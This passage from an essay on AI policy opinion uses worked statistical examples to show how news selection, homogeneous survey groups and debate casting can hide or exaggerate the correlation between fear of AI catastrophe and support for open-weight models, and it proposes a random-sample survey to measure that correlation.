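News coverage can hide a strong link between fear of AI and views on openness. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half fear a catastrophe. Of the 500 who fear it, 400 oppose open weights and 100 support them. Of the 500 who do not, 400 support open weights and 100 oppose them. The correlation between fear and support is −0.6, which is strong. But people who support open weights despite fearing a catastrophe, or oppose them without fearing one, make better stories. If journalists write about 4 per cent of the people with these surprising combinations of views and 1 per cent of the rest, they will write about four people of each of the four kinds. A reader who knew only those sixteen people would find no link between fear and support.

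Studying a group that mostly agrees about the danger has a similar effect. If nearly everyone is very afraid, differences in fear cannot explain much of the disagreement about openness. In a group where fear varies half as much as in the population, a correlation of −0.5 would shrink to about −0.28. One commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* described the participants as "heavily selected" for shared beliefs, and another accepted this as fair for an event about existential risk.

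Fame can also make the link look stronger than it is. A debate organiser may look for one speaker who fears AI and wants models kept closed, and another who thinks the fear is silly and wants everything published. The organiser may not invite people like Alexander, whose views fit neither role.

A survey could settle much of this. It would need to ask a random sample of people separate questions about misuse, concentrated power and accidents at AI companies, then ask whether developers should publish models at each of several levels of ability. With 1,000 respondents, an estimated correlation of −0.15 would have a margin of error of about 0.06, small enough to distinguish it from the −0.47 that the model gives when half of people think open weights do nothing to spread power.
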